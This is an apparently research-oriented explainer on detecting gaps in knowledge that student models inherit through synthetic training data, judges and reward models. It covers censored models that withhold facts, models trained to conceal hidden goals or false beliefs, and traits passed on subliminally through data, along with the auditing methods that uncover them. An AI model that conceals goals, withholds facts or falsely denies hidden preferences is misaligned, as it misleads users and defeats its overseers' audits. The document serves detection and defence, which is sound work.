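A judge can also pull a model back, but only towards the judge's own view. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied models that retrain on whichever of their own outputs a judge accepts. In a simple statistical setting, they proved that the model's estimate eventually converges on the judge's. A stricter judge only makes this happen faster. If the judge is slightly biased, the model may improve at first, then stop improving or get worse.

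Yi and colleagues saw early gains in practice. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then for 40 rounds on those of its own images that a judge rated best. It reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on 60,000 real digits. They say the difference remained partly because the judge tended to reject kinds of image that were harder to generate, which reduced variety.

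Selection can't keep a fact that the model never states, so adding the missing content directly may work better. Kattamuri and colleagues compared filtering out stereotyped instructions with adding gender-swapped versions, such as "male nurse" beside "female nurse". Adding swapped versions cut average bias by 91% in a simple classifier trained on the text, while filtering reduced bias in one case, made no difference in another and doubled it in a third. These figures are shaky, because without any correction the same measure showed the most bias for the set that started with the least. The equivalent for a knowledge gap would be to add lessons that cover the missing subject.

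People can also interrupt the loop, as OpenAI did, but only if they notice the change. They are less likely to notice a deliberate gap than a mention of a goblin, and the developer who created the gap may not want to close it.

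## How can a developer detect and measure an inherited gap?

If a developer suspects a particular gap, the best test is to train two students that differ only in whether their source model had the gap, then compare how often they state the missing facts. Nobody seems to have published this full test for a gap created on purpose, but researchers have tried most of its parts. Finding a gap that nobody suspects is much harder, because most search methods are designed to find something training added.

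### Listing the facts

The test starts with a list of facts that the developer suspects the source omits. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, made one for Chinese models. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and selected 100 on which Qwen3-32B's answers were among the least accurate. They used ten to tune their methods and 90 for testing. GPT-4.1-mini, which answers such questions accurately, answered each question 20 times. The researchers split these answers into single facts, merged duplicates and dropped any fact that appeared fewer than three times. Gemini 3 Flash checked the rest, which left over 1,500 facts.

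The list of facts has to come from a source without the gap. An American model can supply a list for Chinese politics, but several developers may have filtered out the same parts of virology, so a list of virology facts should come from textbooks or experts.

The developer also needs a control list of facts that the source states normally, matched to the first list for difficulty and for how often comparable models mention them. If a student stops mentioning facts from both lists, it has probably become terser or lost knowledge in general.

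Choosing the questions on which the source did worst exaggerates its gap, because some of those answers were bad by chance. The developer should therefore settle the list of questions first, then measure the source again on fresh answers.

### Training the two students

The source without the gap should otherwise be as similar as possible to the source with it. If the gap came from unlearning or refusal training, the developer can use the checkpoint from just before that training. If it came from filtering the pretraining data, the developer needs a second model trained on the unfiltered data, which is expensive.

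Both sources then do the same job, such as answering the same prompts or grading the same kinds of answer. The students start from the same weights and share all their other training data. They should also resemble the model the developer plans to release, because a student that already knows the subject can respond very differently from one that starts from random weights.

### Lacking or withholding?

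Three measurements help show what happened to the missing facts. To measure unprompted mention, the developer asks open questions, such as what to do about a wasp sting, and counts how often the answers include the warning about throat swelling. To measure direct recall, the developer asks for the fact itself, such as which symptom after a sting calls for an ambulance. To measure relearning speed, the developer retrains the student on the subject and compares how quickly it recovers with how quickly a model that never learned the subject learns it.

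| Unprompted mention | Direct recall | Relearning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | Normal | Not needed | The student has the fact but leaves it out unless asked |
| Reduced | Reduced | Much faster than in a model that never learned the subject | The student withholds the fact even when asked |
| Reduced | Reduced | About as slow as in a model that never learned the subject | The student lacks the fact |

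Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned censored Qwen models on examples that encouraged honesty but had nothing to do with China, to avoid teaching the subject during the test. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller of their two models gave 26% of the listed facts before this training and 73% afterwards. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must already have had them.

Prompting can also bring out withheld facts. The researchers put 16 truthful answers to other questions in the prompt, or removed the usual chat formatting so that the model just continued the text. Both methods drew more of these facts from DeepSeek-R1 and two other large Chinese models. But no method removed every false answer, so failing to draw out a fact doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

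A developer can check that these tests recognise withholding by trying them on a model known to withhold, such as those in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which were trained to give hints about a secret word. Internal activations may eventually offer a more direct test. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on activations, and it could tell one model's false denial of a hidden goal from another model's honest denial of the same goal.

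### Calculating the transmission ratio

The transmission ratio divides the gap in the student by the gap in the source:

ratio = (student's rate with ungapped source − student's rate with gapped source) / (ungapped source's rate − gapped source's rate)

In an invented example, the ungapped source mentions 80% of the listed facts and the gapped source mentions 20%, a difference of 60 points. If the ungapped source's student mentions 75% and the gapped source's student mentions 45%, the difference between the students is 30 points. The ratio of the two differences is 0.5, which means half the gap has passed to the gapped source's student. If that student instead mentions 5%, the difference is 70 points and the ratio is about 1.17, so the gap has grown.

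A developer can use the control list to correct this figure. If the student of the gapped source also mentions the control facts 5 points less often, even though the two sources mention them equally often, the first ratio falls from 30/60 to 25/60, or about 0.42.

The ratio has a ceiling because a student that would otherwise mention 75% of the facts can't lose more than 75 points. In this example, the ratio can't exceed 1.25. If the source's gap were 75 points, even a student that never mentioned the facts would have a ratio of only 1. Developers should therefore publish the four rates as well as the ratio.

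Mention and recall need separate ratios. A ratio of 0.5 for mention and zero for recall would mean the student had learned to leave the facts out but would still give them when asked.

### How many questions and training runs?

If the true mention rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of questions each student must answer is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 75% and 65%, this is 7.84 × 0.415 / 0.01, or about 325 questions per student.

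| Mention rates of the two students | Ratio if the source's gap is 60 points | Questions per student |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 45% | 0.50 | 38 |
| 75% and 65% | 0.17 | 325 |
| 75% and 70% | 0.08 | about 1,250 |

More questions also make the ratio more precise. With 325 questions for each student and each source, the ratio of 0.5 in the example would have a margin of error of about ±0.13.

These figures assume independent questions. Ten answers to one question don't count as ten questions, and neither do ten facts from one answer, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If each question covers m facts and their results have a correlation of ρ, then n facts are worth about

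n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Casademunt and colleagues' list has about 17 facts per question. With a correlation of 0.2, which is a guess, its 1,500 facts would be worth about 360.

A developer who asks more questions still measures only the two students they trained. Another pair, trained the same way from a different random seed, could give a different result, and students of one of Yue and Vance's judges did vary widely between runs.

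If mention rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, two students of the same source would differ by about 9 points on average. Comparing one student from each source therefore couldn't establish a 10-point drop. Detecting it reliably would take about ten students per source. A developer could train small students first to estimate this variation before paying for larger ones.

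### Choosing the grader

Casademunt and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash mark each fact on the list as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted. AI judges are much better at checking facts one by one than at answering a general question about what is missing.

A grader that shares the gap can hide the result. If it recognises only half of the correct mentions, the students' rates of 75% and 45% appear to be 37.5% and 22.5%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 140 questions per student instead of 38. The ratio is still 0.5 if the same grader also scores the two sources, but it appears to be 0.25 if a better grader scored them. If the grader rejects every mention, the students look identical.

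A grader that has the facts but withholds them may still be usable. The censored Qwen models could identify their own false answers almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini could, as long as the prompt attributed them to another model. But when the researchers asked the smaller Qwen model whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. A safer approach is to use a grader without the gap and have people check a sample of the answers without knowing which student wrote them.

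### When nobody knows what is missing

A developer who doesn't suspect a gap in any particular subject could start by asking the model what it refuses to discuss. Rager and colleagues automated this by starting the model's reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics", letting it continue, and then testing whether it really refuses each topic. Each confirmed topic is the starting point for the next search. On a model with published safety training data, the method found most of the refused topics, though asking directly did nearly as well. On DeepSeek-R1's 70-billion-parameter student, it found China-related refusals that asking directly had missed. But the method can only find subjects that the model openly refuses to discuss.

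Other methods compare the model with an earlier version of itself, called the base model. A hidden preference may slightly change the probability of each token without being visible in ordinary answers. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) amplifies that change. The method freezes the base model, attaches a small module that works like a learned prompt, and trains the module so that the base model imitates the suspected model's token probabilities on 5,000 ordinary requests. The module is too small to copy every difference, so it mostly captures the strongest consistent one. With the module attached, the base model starts to show the preference in answers about other things, even if the suspected model revealed it only when asked.

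To test this, researchers trained models on number sequences to prefer owls or the soft drink Fanta, and stopped before the preference showed up in unrelated answers. Petri, an AI agent that questions models in many scenarios, then looked for a preference in 30 separate sessions without being told the subject. The table shows the share of sessions in which Petri found the preference.

| Model and hidden preference | Suspected model | Base model with module |
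|---|---|---|
| Llama, owls | 37% | 70% |
| Llama, Fanta | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen, owls | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen, Fanta | 8% | 47% |

Larger modules usually helped much less, because they could copy the suspected model's tendency not to reveal its preference along with the preference itself. The method still worked after further training in mathematics, and Petri found the owl preference in 28 of 30 sessions. However, all the preferences in these tests came from prompts, and a module that works like a prompt may be especially good at recovering them. Talaei and colleagues expect weaker results for biases introduced in other ways.

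The method would probably miss a silent omission. For small changes, the module's training error on a request is approximately

½ Σ p(y) · ( Δ(y) − φ(y) )²

where p(y) is the base model's probability for token y, Δ(y) is how much the suspected model changed that token's log-probability, and φ(y) is how much the module changes it. A token that the base model hardly ever predicts therefore has almost no effect. In an answer about pasta, words about viruses are already so unlikely that making them rarer makes no practical difference. Requests about medicine would help, but amplifying the omission would only make the model mention viruses less, and an auditor could easily overlook that. Also, if the developer filtered virology out of the pretraining data, there is no earlier version that knew it.

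*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with its earlier version in a way that gives unlikely words more weight. It runs both on about 1,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first 30 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) rose most, then counts which tokens made the list most often. A token can make the list even if it remains very unlikely. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions.

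Their hardest test was a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold, and then conceal, 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly. The method found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. One was "chocolate", which matched the false belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Such a token reveals only the subject of a belief, so an investigator still has to work out what changed. The tokens found also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text, for example, produced words for colours, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish.

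The method counts only increases, so it would miss a subject that the model had stopped mentioning. A developer could try swapping the two models, so that words the gap had suppressed would count as increases. For omissions, this seems more promising than Distill to Detect because it can count even unlikely words, but it would need testing on a model with a known gap. Kocher and colleagues examined a model trained never to say the word "smile" and found "selfies" and "photos" among the tokens that had risen. But that model had also learned to give hints about its secret word, which probably explains the related words. A model that simply avoided virology might not show a rise in related words.

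A third comparison uses the models' internal activations and can show what either model has that the other lacks. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) run two models on the same text and train a dictionary of features (recurring patterns in the activations) to reconstruct what each model computed. They reserve some features for each model and have the two share the rest. The models don't need a common ancestor, so a developer could compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one from another company.

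The method found a feature for Chinese Communist Party alignment in a Qwen model and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model, though neither topic was specified in advance. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored its answers. If a model had not learned a subject, a feature for that subject might appear only on the other model's side of the dictionary. If it had learned the subject but withheld it, it might instead have an extra feature for avoiding the subject, as with Qwen.

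Nobody has a complete list of the real differences between Llama and Qwen, so the researchers measured accuracy on artificial data with known differences. Reserving features for each model helped them find more of those differences but usually also produced more false alarms. A developer would also need to run the models on text about the missing subject, because otherwise nothing in the data would lead the dictionary to include a feature for it.

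### Searching the training data

A developer can also look for a hidden trait in the data before training a student on it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* treats the problem as a search for the system prompt s that makes a dataset's answers most likely, by minimising the average of

−log p(y | x, s)

over its prompts x and answers y. If the teacher wrote the data under a hidden system prompt, that prompt should in theory give the lowest average.

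The researchers can't try every possible prompt, so they first train a "soft prompt", a set of 128 vectors that stand in for words, and then ask the model to write out its system prompt in plain language. They build the written version one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best predict the data.

The researchers tested the method on number sequences from Qwen teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method based on the same idea succeeded in 17, and seven other methods succeeded in none. The search also worked on data from Llama teachers, even though that data had barely changed the Llama students trained on it. The method is therefore useful as an early warning, since the same data might affect a student trained differently. The Llama students did pick up the preference when the researchers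 added a few random tokens or emojis to the system prompt during both training and testing.

The method also works on preference comparisons selected to pass on sycophancy or malice. The researchers ran the search three times on each of five student models. For nearly all the models, at least one recovered prompt usually let an AI auditor name the trait. When the comparisons were chosen at random, the auditor could almost never name it. But a recovered prompt can contain invented details, such as a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs" in one of the prompts for sycophancy.

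This may be the best of these methods for a teacher whose system prompt tells it to avoid a subject, because the search could recover the instruction, at least roughly. An instruction never to mention virology would be harder to recover from maths lessons, where it hardly changes what the teacher writes. If the gap came from filtering, there is no instruction to find, and the search might return only the data's most obvious feature, such as its style.

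### Searching a reward model

A reward model outputs scores rather than text, so the developer has to infer from the scores which features it rewards. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. The explanation might be that the reward model gives higher scores to step-by-step instructions. Another model then adds step-by-step instructions to the lower-scoring answer and removes them from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. The researchers then train the explainer to produce more explanations that pass.

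On new pairs, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's explanations passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. More than half therefore failed in at least one direction. From 50 pairs, the researchers identified six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including padding, formal wording and precise statements of uncertainty. They then trained that model on examples in which the worse answers had these features. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

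All six suspicious preferences were for added or reworded content. The explainer looks for something more prominent in the higher-scoring answer, so it could only indirectly describe a reward for leaving something out, for example as a preference for brevity. The method is even less suited to finding a fact that the reward model lacks. Adding that fact would leave the score unchanged, and the method would discard the explanation as a failure, even though the unchanged score is the result that matters to someone looking for a gap.

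If the developer suspects that the reward model lacks a particular fact, a simpler version of the test should work. The developer writes pairs of answers that are identical except that one includes the fact, and compares their scores. OpenAI's reward audit made a similar comparison between answers with and without "goblin". Many reward models favour longer answers, so the developer should also score a version with an irrelevant sentence of the same length in place of the fact. If the answer with the fact scores no higher than this version, the reward model may lack the fact. For facts that fit in one word, exhaustive token search could show whether the reward model ranks the right answer unusually low.

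### Keeping records

An inherited gap is easier to detect and measure if the developer knows which models produced the training data. The record for each item should name the model that wrote it, with its version and system prompt, and any models that later rewrote, filtered or graded it. It should also list those models' teachers, since Li and colleagues found that a judge's favouritism extended to students of its students.

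A record of the training data needs to include the source of the answers as well as the prompts. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned their censored Qwen models on a standard set of chat questions and answers, and the models became more truthful about subjects that are sensitive in China. The models became less truthful when the same questions were paired with answers written by DeepSeek.

If a developer discovers a gap in one model, good records let them find everything that model wrote or graded. They can then have a model without the gap redo only those items, which provides the training data for the second student in the paired test.

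The developer should also keep the answers that judges rejected, along with their scores. If a judge rejects most correct answers about viruses, the accepted answers will show that few of them cover viruses, but not why. A few wrongful rejections can teach a student model to withhold information, and a developer who kept only the accepted answers couldn't find them.

If the records are missing, a model may still show traces of its teacher. When Kocher and colleagues compared Llama with the version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, the tokens that had risen most included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These words suggest that the teacher reasons before answering, but other reasoning models use them too, and the words don't show what the teacher left out.
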